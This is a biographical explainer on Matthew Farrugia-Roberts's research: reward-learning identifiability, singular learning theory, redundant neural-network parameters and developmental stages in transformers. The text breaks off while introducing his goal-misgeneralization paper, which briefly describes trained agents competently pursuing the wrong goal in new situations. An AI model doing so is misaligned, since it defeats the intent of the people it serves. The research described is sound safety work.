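# The career of Matthew Farrugia-Roberts in AI safety research

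## Studies in Melbourne and first work on AI alignment, to 2022

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts is a computer scientist from the University of Melbourne who has been a doctoral student at the University of Oxford since 2024. His work is on the theory and science of deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks), and AI safety is his motive for it. On his profile page at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, he gives his focus as "understanding emergent goal-directedness in learned AI systems". He means that training can lead a system to pursue a goal that nobody wrote into it and that its developers might not have chosen.

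He took a Bachelor of Science and a Master of Computer Science at Melbourne, with an exchange semester at ETH Zürich. He writes on his Oxford Department of Computer Science page that he specialised during those years in statistical learning theory and the theory of computation. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of when a model that fits a sample will also do well on new data, and much of his later research uses it. He also worked as a research assistant at Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics.

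Career advice seems to have influenced Farrugia-Roberts's choice of direction. In comments on the funding site Manifund, he says a local effective altruism group's coaching programme was "pivotal" for him early on. He also credits the career guide and podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want to work on pressing global problems.

Farrugia-Roberts's first research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, came out of a 2021 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, where Adam Gleave supervised him. In a comment on Farrugia-Roberts's later grant proposal, *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*, Gleave recalled that the two kept collaborating after the internship to get the project published, with fairly limited involvement on Gleave's part.

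### Reward learning and its ambiguity

The project concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent, at each step, observes the state of its environment, picks an action, lands in a new state and receives a reward, a number that a reward function assigns to that step. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 one step ahead is worth 9 now. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected return, and a policy's regret is the gap between its expected return and the best achievable.

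All of this requires a reward function, and it is hard to write a good one by hand for complicated real-world tasks. Reward learning algorithms infer the function from evidence about what people want. One kind of evidence is demonstrations by an expert, and inferring a reward function from them is called inverse reinforcement learning. Another is comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. Companies tune chatbots with human feedback based on this idea.

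Many reward functions fit the same evidence, and more evidence of the same kind does not always help. If two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, an observer could watch an optimal expert forever without learning which one the expert had in mind. Earlier researchers mostly responded by adding assumptions until a single reward function remained. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Stuart Russell, Alessandro Abate and Gleave instead accepted the ambiguity and worked out how large it is for each kind of data. Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts were joint first authors. The preprint dates from March 2022, and the final version appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues.

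They treat a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would collect with unlimited time. Two reward functions with the same output are indistinguishable from that data. An application, such as computing an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward, and two reward functions that give the same result there are interchangeable for that purpose. So the ambiguity is harmless exactly when all the reward functions that fit the data also lead to the same result in the application. The remaining task is to find, for each data source and each application, every change to the reward that leaves the output unchanged.

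The best-known change of this kind is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero for states where the run ends. Then replace the reward R(s, a, s′), for going from state s to state s′ by action a, with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent in state A can either leave at once for a reward of 5, or walk to state B for no reward and receive 10 on the next step. Walking to B has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is better by 4. Now let Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 6. Leaving at once now gives 5 − 2 = 3. Walking to B gives 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and the next step gives 10 − 6 = 4, for a return of 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7. The individual rewards have changed by different amounts, but both returns have dropped by 2, so walking to B is still better by 4.

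This happens in every environment because the added terms cancel. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and each later step likewise cancels the positive term from the step before. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Whatever the agent does from a given starting state, its total reward falls by Φ(s₀), so the ranking of its options does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues characterised the full set of changes that do so in a given environment, then did the same for other objects, including imperfect experts and several kinds of comparison.

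One of the new changes, called S′-redistribution, matters a good deal for safety. It applies when an action has uncertain results and the reward depends on the next state. Only the action's average reward then affects an expert's choices, so reward can be shifted between the possible next states as long as the average stays the same.

The main results, for unlimited data from a single environment, come out as follows.

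| Data source | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find an optimal policy in that environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole runs | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start; any change to steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start; any change to unreachable steps | Yes |
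| Runs by an expert who makes more mistakes when the stakes are small | Any potential shaping; S′-redistribution; any change to unreachable steps | Yes |
| Runs by an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of runs | Multiplication by a positive constant and any change to impossible steps; in some environments much more | Not always |

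As the last row shows, a judge who sometimes errs can be a better source of information than one who never does. In the model of noisy judgement that Skalse and colleagues use, errors become rarer as the gap between two returns widens. With the noise at a standard setting, a judge picks the better of two runs about 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1, and about 95% of the time if they differ by 3. With enough repetitions, the error rate therefore shows how much better one run is, whereas an error-free judge only ever shows which is better. Knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to choose between options that involve chance. If three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, an even gamble between the best and the worst beats the middle one, but if they are worth 0, 9 and 10, it does not, even though the order is the same. The advantage of noise depends on its having this exact form,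 as Skalse and colleagues point out, and human error may not have it.

The ambiguity is usually tolerable while the agent stays in the environment where the reward was learned, but it becomes much more serious when the agent moves to another. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y equally often, and the true reward is 2 either way. A learned reward of 100 for X and −96 for Y has the same average, so it fits an expert's demonstrations equally well. But if the action leads to X nine times in ten in the new environment, the learned reward averages 80.4 while the true one is still 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old, for any choice of average rewards there is a reward function that fits the old data perfectly and gives the agent's actions those averages. The theorem covers expert demonstrations and requires rewards that depend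 on the next state; S′-redistribution disappears if reward depends only on the current state and the action. Even so, training in a simulator and deploying in the world is common practice, and a small mismatch between the two is hard to rule out.

The paper's reassuring results also depend on the strong assumptions that data are unlimited and that the people supplying them behave exactly as modelled, which real people don't. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* later relaxed the assumption that the expert discounts the future at a constant rate per step, as γ does. Behavioural research suggests that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. Skalse and Abate found that demonstrations from such experts generally do not contain enough information to identify the right optimal policy,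 even in the environment where the expert acted.

### Daniel Murfet and the metauni reading group

Skalse and colleagues thank Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, among others, for discussions. Murfet also supervised Farrugia-Roberts's master's thesis on redundant network parameters. From June 2022 to February 2024, the two ran a weekly AI safety reading group at metauni, a small community of scholars who meet in 3D virtual environments. Farrugia-Roberts writes in *AI Safety Reading Group at metauni* that three to five people came each week, sometimes with a guest presenter, and that they mostly examined technical papers on AI safety and occasionally a philosophical one.

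Volunteers ran the group. After it had stopped, the organisers raised $815 for it on Manifund in a round that rewarded past projects. Of this, $401 came through Farrugia-Roberts's own donations, so the total is a poor measure of how much outsiders valued the group. He expected it to raise little money, given the attendance, and based his case on its effect on the participants. He wrote that it had a "pretty sizable impact on at least my career", and he thought the same was true of Murfet's.

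Murfet, an algebraic geometer by training, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he had cared about the mathematics of learning before he cared about alignment. When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher in the field, asked whether that mathematics was useful for alignment, Murfet at first said no. He changed his mind as he read more and came to expect AI systems that could do a mathematician's work for pennies. Of the conversations that helped, he singled out those with Farrugia-Roberts, "in my orbit probably the person who cared about alignment the most". He credits Gietelink Oldenziel with forcing the question, so the student was one influence among several. By 2024, alignment motivated most of Murfet's research.

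### Singular learning theory

This mathematics was singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed with his students and collaborators over more than two decades. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate explanation and updates it as data arrive. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

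For a neural network, each candidate is a parameter, meaning one complete setting of all the network's weights and biases. The loss measures how badly the network predicts with that setting. Classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different predictions and that any small change to a parameter changes the predictions a little. Under those conditions, the posterior settles into a bell curve around the best parameter as data accumulate, and the curve steadily narrows.

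Neural networks break both conditions. A hidden unit of the common ReLU type outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not change the function the network computes. In SLT this is called degeneracy, which means that the parameter can change in some directions while the function, or at least the loss, stays the same. Murfet told Filan that the doubling-and-halving kind is boring because it is present more or less everywhere. The interesting fact is that different solutions to the same task can have different amounts of degeneracy.

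The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this. Murfet illustrates it with a simple loss function of ten variables instead of a neural network. Suppose that near one solution the loss rises like the sum of ten squares, x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀². Any step away increases the loss, and the LLC is half the number of squares, 10/2 = 5. Near another solution only eight of the squares appear, so two variables can change without affecting the loss, and the LLC is 8/2 = 4. A lower LLC means a more degenerate and, in this sense, simpler solution. The loss of a real network can have a much more complicated shape than a sum of squares, so the general definition uses volume. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, so a simpler solution has a larger volume of parameters around it with nearly the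 same loss.

Room matters to a Bayesian learner because the posterior probability of a region adds up over every parameter in it. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of that total (before the probabilities are scaled to sum to one), so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For a region around a solution with loss L, after n data points, Watanabe's formula gives approximately

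free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which Farrugia-Roberts co-wrote, gives the fuller version, with a further term in log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm, so simplicity matters most when data are scarce, and accuracy eventually outweighs it as the data grow.

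Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 2, and another has a loss of 0.08 and an LLC of 10. Using natural logarithms, their free energies at n = 1,000 are about 114 and 149, so the posterior is almost entirely concentrated on the first, simpler solution. At n = 10,000 they are about 1,018 and 892, so the posterior favors the second, more accurate one. The free energies are equal where 0.02n = 8 log n, at about n = 3,230. The shift is abrupt. Counting only the loss and LLC terms, the odds go from 100 to 1 for the simpler solution at about 2,970 data points to 100 to 1 against it at about 3,500.

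The posterior jumps from one kind of solution to another that is more complex and more accurate, rather than slowly narrowing as a bell curve would. A larger network may go through a series of these jumps, which researchers in the field call phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. The appeal for someone worried about what a trained system has learned is fairly clear, because if structure forms in distinct steps, one might be able to detect it as it forms.

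The formula describes Bayesian learning with a great deal of data, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of parameters to reduce the loss on one small batch of examples at a time. Murfet told Filan that nobody has rigorously justified the step from one process to the other. The terms left out of the approximation can also matter. In one small model that Murfet and his colleagues studied, the prior's contribution was not negligible at the amounts of data they used.

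Calculating λ exactly takes heavy algebraic geometry even for small models, and Murfet was at first pessimistic about doing it at scale. Researchers instead sample parameters near the trained one, using a noisy version of gradient descent, and estimate the LLC from their losses. Zach Furman and Edmund Lau found that this gives fairly accurate answers for deep linear networks with up to a hundred million weights. These are a simplified type of network whose true LLC the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out. No one knows the true value for a language model. In 2024 Murfet thought the absolute numbers for language models were probably wrong, and that a sudden change in the estimate during training deserved more trust than the estimate itself.

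## The master's thesis on redundant network parameters and its papers, 2022 to 2024

Farrugia-Roberts finished his master's thesis, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, at Melbourne in late 2022. It is about hidden units that duplicate each other or do nothing, which are one source of the degeneracy at the centre of SLT. According to his later grant proposal, the thesis received a mark of 95 or higher, a level for students "typically encountered only a handful of times throughout an academic career". Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, lists it among a series of master's theses, and Farrugia-Roberts thanks Murfet for feedback in both papers that came out of it. A university scholarship and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on large-scale risks, paid for the research.

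### When hidden units are redundant

The network in the thesis papers is about as small as a neural network gets. It takes one number x and returns another. In between is a single layer of h hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight b, adds a bias c and applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight a and adds everything to an output bias d:

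f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

A parameter is therefore a list of 3h + 1 numbers. (The results extend to several inputs and outputs.)

Some changes to the list never affect the function. Two hidden units can be swapped, because the order of a sum doesn't matter, and the signs of all three of a unit's numbers can be flipped, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that for almost all parameters, these changes, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve the function. A typical parameter with two hidden units is therefore one of exactly eight equivalent parameters (two orders times four choices of sign). With ten units there are about 3.7 billion, but they are still isolated points, so any small change to one of them changes the function.

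The exceptions are the reducible parameters, whose function a network with fewer hidden units could compute exactly. Sussmann showed that a parameter is reducible if and only if it meets at least one of four conditions.

| Condition | Why a unit is redundant | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A unit has zero outgoing weight | It adds nothing to the output | Delete it |
| A unit has zero incoming weight | It adds the same constant for every x | Delete it and add the constant to the output bias |
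| Two units have the same incoming weight and bias | Their contributions are proportional | Merge them and add their outgoing weights |
| Two units have opposite incoming weights and biases | Their contributions are proportional, with a change of sign | Merge them and subtract one outgoing weight from the other |

Suppose a network with two hidden units computes 5 tanh(x), and both units have an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of 0. The outgoing weights could be 2 and 3, −100 and 105, or any other pair that sums to 5. These choices form a line in parameter space.

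The line is only part of the functional equivalence class, the set of all parameters that make the network compute this function. Where a₂ = 0, the second unit contributes nothing, so its incoming weight and bias can take any values, and the line meets a plane of equivalent parameters. The class also includes a surface where the second unit has zero incoming weight and the output bias cancels the unit's constant contribution.

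### Equivalent parameters and the paths between them

Earlier work on functional equivalence had mostly excluded reducible parameters. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* fully describes their functional equivalence classes for this kind of network. Farrugia-Roberts is the sole author, and the paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

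His method is an algorithm that turns every parameter in a class into the same standard one. The algorithm applies the operations in the table until none of them is possible any more. It then flips signs so that every remaining incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units by incoming weight and, in case of a tie, by bias. Take a network with four hidden units:

f(x) = 1 + 2 tanh(x + 1) − 3 tanh(−x − 1) + 4 tanh(0x + 0.5) + 0 tanh(7x + 2).

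The last unit contributes nothing. The third always contributes 4 tanh(0.5), or about 1.85, which is added to the output bias. The second has the same incoming weight and bias as the first but with the signs flipped, so the two merge into a unit with outgoing weight 2 − (−3) = 5. This leaves 2.85 + 5 tanh(x + 1), with one working unit and three blank ones, whose weights and biases are all zero. The algorithm has to repeat its checks because one operation can make another possible. For instance, if two matching units have outgoing weights of 3 and −3, they merge into a unit with zero outgoing weight, which is also redundant.

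Two parameters with the same number of hidden units compute the same function exactly when the algorithm gives the same result for both. Running the algorithm in reverse from that result gives every parameter of that size that computes the function. These parameters form a union of fairly simple sets, one for each way the algorithm can remove, merge, flip and move units to reach the result.

Other researchers had already worked out part of this by starting with smaller networks and adding units. In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari catalogued the ways to add one hidden unit without changing the function a network computes, and in 2021 Berfin Şimşek and colleagues extended the catalogue to several units. Farrugia-Roberts points out that the resulting sets of enlarged networks are much like the classes in the NeurIPS paper. Şimşek and colleagues had also constructed similar paths between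 equivalent parameters. The algorithm for standardising reducible parameters was Farrugia-Roberts's own contribution.

The paper's two main theorems concern these paths. A chain of straight segments connects any reducible parameter to every other member of its class, and the network computes the same function at every point on the way. Such a path exists because a reducible parameter always has more units than the function needs. For example, if unit 1 computes 5 tanh(x) and unit 2 is blank, three segments swap them. The first raises unit 2's incoming weight from 0 to 1, which has no effect while its outgoing weight is zero. The second lowers unit 1's outgoing weight from 5 to 0 while raising unit 2's from 0 to 5, so that the two always add up to 5. The third lowers unit 1's incoming weight to 0. Swapping two working units takes nine segments, with a blank unit as temporary storage.

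Farrugia-Roberts proved that seven segments are enough for a path like this, however large the network, if the function needs at most half of the available hidden units. There is then room to copy all the working units into spare ones at once instead of one after another. The odd-numbered segments shift outgoing weights, and the three in between adjust the incoming weights and biases of units whose outgoing weights are zero at that moment. With fewer spare units, a path still exists, but it sometimes needs more segments.

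Parameters that implement the same function have the same loss, so each of these paths is a flat route through the loss landscape, the surface on which gradient descent moves downhill. If training settles at a reducible parameter, the solution is therefore degenerate in SLT's sense. The theorems do not give the solution's LLC, which also depends on how steeply the loss rises away from the class and on whether several pieces of the class meet at that point. Flatness can also have other sources. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues found low-loss paths between networks along which the function does change.

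### Rank and nearby compressible parameters

In a companion paper, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023), Farrugia-Roberts treated the same redundancies as opportunities for compression. Engineers can often replace a trained network with a smaller one that behaves almost identically, and he proposed studying the ideal case, in which the behavior is exactly the same. The rank of a parameter is the smallest number of hidden units needed to compute its function, so the four-unit network above has rank 1.

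The algorithm for computing the rank drops the units with zero incoming weight, flips signs where necessary, and sorts the remaining units so that those that can merge are adjacent. The rank is the number of groups of mergeable units whose outgoing weights do not add up to zero. The running time is proportional to h log h, where h is the number of units, so doubling the number of units only slightly more than doubles the running time.

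A trained network is hardly ever exactly reducible, though, because any difference between two units' incoming weights stops the units from merging. Farrugia-Roberts therefore also defined the proximate rank, the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most a small amount ε. For example, a two-unit network that computes 2 tanh(x) + 3 tanh(1.01x) has rank 2. Changing both incoming weights to 1.005 lets the units merge, so at ε = 0.005 the proximate rank is 1. Since similar parameters compute similar functions, a low proximate rank means that a smaller network can compute approximately the same function.

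Finding the lowest rank a network can reach when each parameter moves by at most ε is much harder than finding its current rank. The paper gives a quick method for estimating it, which takes the units in order and puts each one in the first group whose first unit is within ε, or starts a new group if there is none. Suppose ε = 0.1 and three units have incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, biases of 0 and outgoing weights of 1. The second unit joins the first, but the third is 0.2 away from the first and starts its own group, so the method returns 2. The right answer is 1, because all three weights can move to 1.1. The method never returns too low a number, so a low result proves that the network is compressible, but a high result doesn't rule that out.

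In this example, starting from the middle would have fixed the problem. In general, each unit is a point in a plane whose coordinates are the unit's incoming weight and bias, and the task includes covering a set of points with as few squares of side 2ε as possible. Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether a parameter's proximate rank is at most some number r is NP-complete. Given the right evidence, a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer to such a problem. But a fast method that always solved the problem would also solve thousands of others that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

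The proof starts from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Farrugia-Roberts turned a formula into a pattern of points that a certain number of squares can cover only if the formula has a solution. Nimrod Megiddo and Kenneth Supowit had already shown in 1984 that an equivalent covering problem is hard. The new step was to turn the points into a network with one hidden unit for each point. He shifted the points so that every incoming weight and bias is at least 2ε, and set every outgoing weight to 2ε. No change of size ε can then bring a weight to zero, so merging hidden units is the only way to reduce their number. The network is close to one with r hidden units exactly when r squares can cover the points.

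This result concerns the worst case, and he warns against reading too much into it. The networks in the proof are pathological, with weights placed precisely between several more compressible alternatives. Clustering data by the k-means criterion is also NP-hard in general, yet simple algorithms do it well on much real data. The paper leaves open the empirical question of whether the same holds for trained networks.

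*Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (2024), a shorter treatment, followed at a NeurIPS workshop on compression. Its abstract omits the hardness result and describes the set of all parameters up to a given rank as a union of linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin). The subspaces arise because each way of removing a unit requires certain weights to be zero, equal or opposite, or to add up to zero.

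### Limits and later work

Farrugia-Roberts notes in both papers that a parameter picked at random has zero probability of being reducible, but he argues that training favours some parameters over others, and that these may include simple solutions. Reducible parameters could also matter even if training never reaches one, because they affect how learning proceeds at nearby parameters.

Some evidence suggests that low proximate rank is worth looking for in trained networks. In 2021, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported that trained networks contained many units with weak or correlated outputs, which they could remove or merge without much effect on performance. These operations closely resemble Sussmann's. But a network can be compressible without being near a reducible parameter, since very different parameters sometimes compute similar functions, and a practical compression method only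 has to preserve the outputs on inputs that occur in practice. Farrugia-Roberts's papers are theoretical and do not measure how often trained networks have low proximate rank.

Farrugia-Roberts says the architecture he studied, a single hidden layer of tanh units, is "not immediately relevant to modern deep learning". Three of the four conditions still apply to any ordinary layer in a larger network, because any unit can contribute nothing to the output, be constant or duplicate another unit. Only the sign flip depends on tanh. Larger networks also have other redundancies, for example between layers, which the two papers do not catalogue, so his algorithms would find some of the redundancies in such a network but could not guarantee finding all of them.

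Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, cite the thesis in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on how to understand networks from the inside. They argue that degeneracy makes a network's algorithm harder to read, since many of the numbers inside the network don't affect what it computes. They want a description that stays the same under every change that preserves the network's function. Their notion of redundancy is broader than Sussmann's. For instance, if one unit's output is always the sum of two others' on the training data, there is some freedom to change the weights even though no two units match.

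Bushnaq and colleagues also wanted to count near-degeneracy, for much the same reason that Farrugia-Roberts went from rank to proximate rank. In one of their examples the loss is c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. Very close to the minimum, the first term dominates and the learning coefficient is 1/2. At a coarser tolerance, the second term dominates and the coefficient is 1/4, so the solution looks simpler than it strictly is. They acknowledge that how to choose the tolerance is an open problem. Their tools come mainly from Watanabe's theory, so their citation of the thesis is better evidence that interpretability researchers knew it than that they needed its theorems.

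Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study the same redundancies in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They still consider networks with a single hidden layer, but they allow any activation function that isn't a straight line, including ReLU. They build on the catalogue by Şimşek and colleagues and a later one by Flavio Martinelli and colleagues.

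Theiss and colleagues examine the common practice in neuroscience and machine learning of inferring what a network computes from which inputs produce similar activity in its hidden units. A unit with zero outgoing weight adds to that activity but does not affect the output. They show that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their patterns of similarity are almost uncorrelated, and that networks with different functions can have very similar patterns. The ambiguity grows with the number of spare units. Under some conditions, it disappears when, among the parameters that compute the same function, only those with the smallest weights are considered. Each feature's share of the hidden activity then reflects how much it contributes to the output.

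## Work with David Krueger's group and Timaeus, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, Farrugia-Roberts asked for a grant on Manifund to cover a six-week gap between paid research jobs. He proposed to write a literature review of SLT, based on the survey he had done for his thesis. The project raised $10,650, of which $10,530 came from Gleave, his former supervisor at CHAI.

Gleave explained on Farrugia-Roberts's grant page that he made the grant because alignment researchers had suddenly become very interested in SLT and a good introduction could save many of them time. He was much less sure about the theory itself, and wrote that "This grant is definitely not me endorsing singular learning theory". Experiments on deep networks contradict some predictions of traditional statistical learning theory, so it needs a replacement, but he thought grand theories of deep learning appear occasionally and rarely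 succeed. He was also wary because SLT had existed for decades before it became popular in machine learning. And if it did explain neural networks, the knowledge could speed up AI capabilities as well as safety.

In a 2024 progress update, Farrugia-Roberts wrote, "I consider this project to have failed", because he had only a sketch of the review. But during the six weeks he had also replicated an earlier experiment on in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, and the replication became the basis of a joint paper. He also learned to run experiments on chips that Google offers free to researchers, and taught other alignment researchers to do the same in a tutorial. He had pitched the grant to Gleave more broadly, as a way to fill the gap with useful alignment work, and by that measure he thought it had succeeded.

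### Posts in Cambridge and at Timaeus

Straight after the six weeks, he started full-time research at David Krueger's AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge. Timaeus is a non-profit that applies SLT to alignment. Its launch post, from October 2023, lists him as a research assistant in Krueger's lab and as one of Timaeus's outside collaborators. Murfet was Timaeus's research director, and its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had also worked in Krueger's lab.

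Farrugia-Roberts was later a research associate at Timaeus. According to his Oxford page, he held this post before moving to Oxford in 2024, but the page gives no dates. He wrote in the progress update that he expected his project at Krueger's lab to end in the second half of 2024, so the Timaeus post was probably short.

Sources differ on his affiliation in this period. An early 2024 Timaeus progress report credits its research to Timaeus staff, Murfet's Melbourne group and "independent AI safety researchers", and the joint paper's preprint lists Farrugia-Roberts as independent. The final version explains that he did part of the work as an independent researcher with private sponsors, part at Timaeus and part at Oxford. The paper was a side project during his time with Krueger.

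### Stages in the training of transformers

Timaeus's first research programme was developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Its founders hoped that important structures form in phase transitions, that researchers could detect these transitions, and that this would lead to tests that help prevent dangerous capabilities from developing. They acknowledged that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in neural networks, or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

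In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts, Liam Carroll, Susan Wei and Murfet looked for them in two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One transformer, with about 3 million weights, learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input.

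The team saved copies of each model throughout training and estimated the LLC of each copy by sampling nearby parameters:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss of the current parameter),

where n is the number of data points and β is a scaling factor. If small changes to the weights do a lot of damage, the estimate is high. The team then plotted the estimates over time and put a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. This gave five stages for each model. For the language model they were as follows.

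| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Second half of the induction circuit; in-context learning |
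| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

An induction circuit continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mira Voss" appears once and "Mira" appears again later, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Voss" next. It needs two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in the text. Previous-token heads record which token came before each position. Induction heads use that record to find what followed the current token last time.

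The team used separate tests to find out what happened in each stage. For example, setting the model's position information to zero made little difference in the first stage but increased the loss from the second stage on. The stage boundaries matched such changes only roughly. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before any test of the model's outputs or attention patterns showed it.

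The regression model first learned to answer zero every time, which is the best guess without looking at the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use the examples, and its LLC rose by 149. Over the next 280,000 steps the LLC fell by about 56, while many weights near the output went to zero. Performance on typical problems kept improving, but the model got worse at problems with unusually large inputs. This may be the paper's most interesting result for safety, because a developer who tracked only the ordinary loss would have seen steady progress and missed that the model was becoming more fragile.

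It is less clear why the method works. The LLC estimate assumes that the parameter is at a minimum of the loss, which isn't true in the middle of training, so the justification is that the stages match other measurements. The theory of phase transitions described earlier suggests that complexity should increase, but the LLC sometimes fell. The vanishing weights may explain part of the fall in the regression model, but the language model's small drop in the third stage "remains mysterious", according to *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the preprint. The language results come from a single training run, while the team trained the regression model five times.

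Timaeus nonetheless wrote in its early 2024 report that it was substantially more confident in its research agenda. It also began to use the term "developmental stages", because the changes were not necessarily fast in training steps. The results make the approach more credible, but two small models are little evidence of how most structure forms in large ones. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC of a whole model. A dangerous capability that needed only a small change could therefore go unnoticed. Even when the LLC curve reveals a change, researchers still have to work out what changed.

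Farrugia-Roberts led the writing of the final text and helped with the code and tuning for the regression experiments. A shorter version, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, won the best paper award at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to Timaeus's review of the year. The full paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

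### From a general method to memorised tasks

A follow-up paper, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), examined one kind of transition more closely. Carroll, Hoogland, Farrugia-Roberts and Murfet trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of M tasks, where a task is a hidden rule that connects inputs to outputs. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a model on an unlimited supply of new tasks.

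A model can solve these problems by memorising the M tasks and identifying which one fits the examples, or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for tasks that were not in the training data. Suppose the only training tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the first example has input 1 and output 1.5. At the paper's noise level, the memorising method selects "multiply by 1" with near certainty, while ridge regression estimates a multiplier of 1.33. Memorisation is better if the true task is one of the two. If the true task is "multiply by 1.5", ridge regression is closer and improves with more examples, while the memorising method stays at 1.

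With few tasks, the transformers memorised them from the start. With 362 or more, they learned something like ridge regression and kept it. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then abandoned it for memorisation, so further training made them worse at new tasks. Other researchers had already observed this reversal, and Carroll and colleagues offered an explanation based on the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in Watanabe's free energy formula. Ridge regression is simpler than memorisation but slightly less accurate on the training tasks, so training should favour it early and memorisation later.

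Their measurements partly support this. As M grew, the accuracy advantage of memorisation shrank, and its LLC rose past that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the reversal first appeared. But above 32 tasks, the LLC of the memorising models stopped rising, which the team had not expected. The formula also implies that models should always memorise eventually, yet above the threshold they never switched from ridge regression to memorisation. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the models were too small, needed more training or were following a different principle from Bayesian learning.

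### Goal misgeneralization

In his work with Krueger, Farrugia-Roberts returned to reinforcement learning. In his first alignment paper, he had studied when data about human preferences determine the right reward function. But an agent can learn the wrong goal even from the right reward function. In goal misgeneralization, an agent that did well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examines why ordinary training allows this and how a different training objective could prevent it. Karim Abdel Sadek and Farrugia-Roberts contributed equally, and their co-authors included Krueger and Michael Dennis of Google DeepMind.

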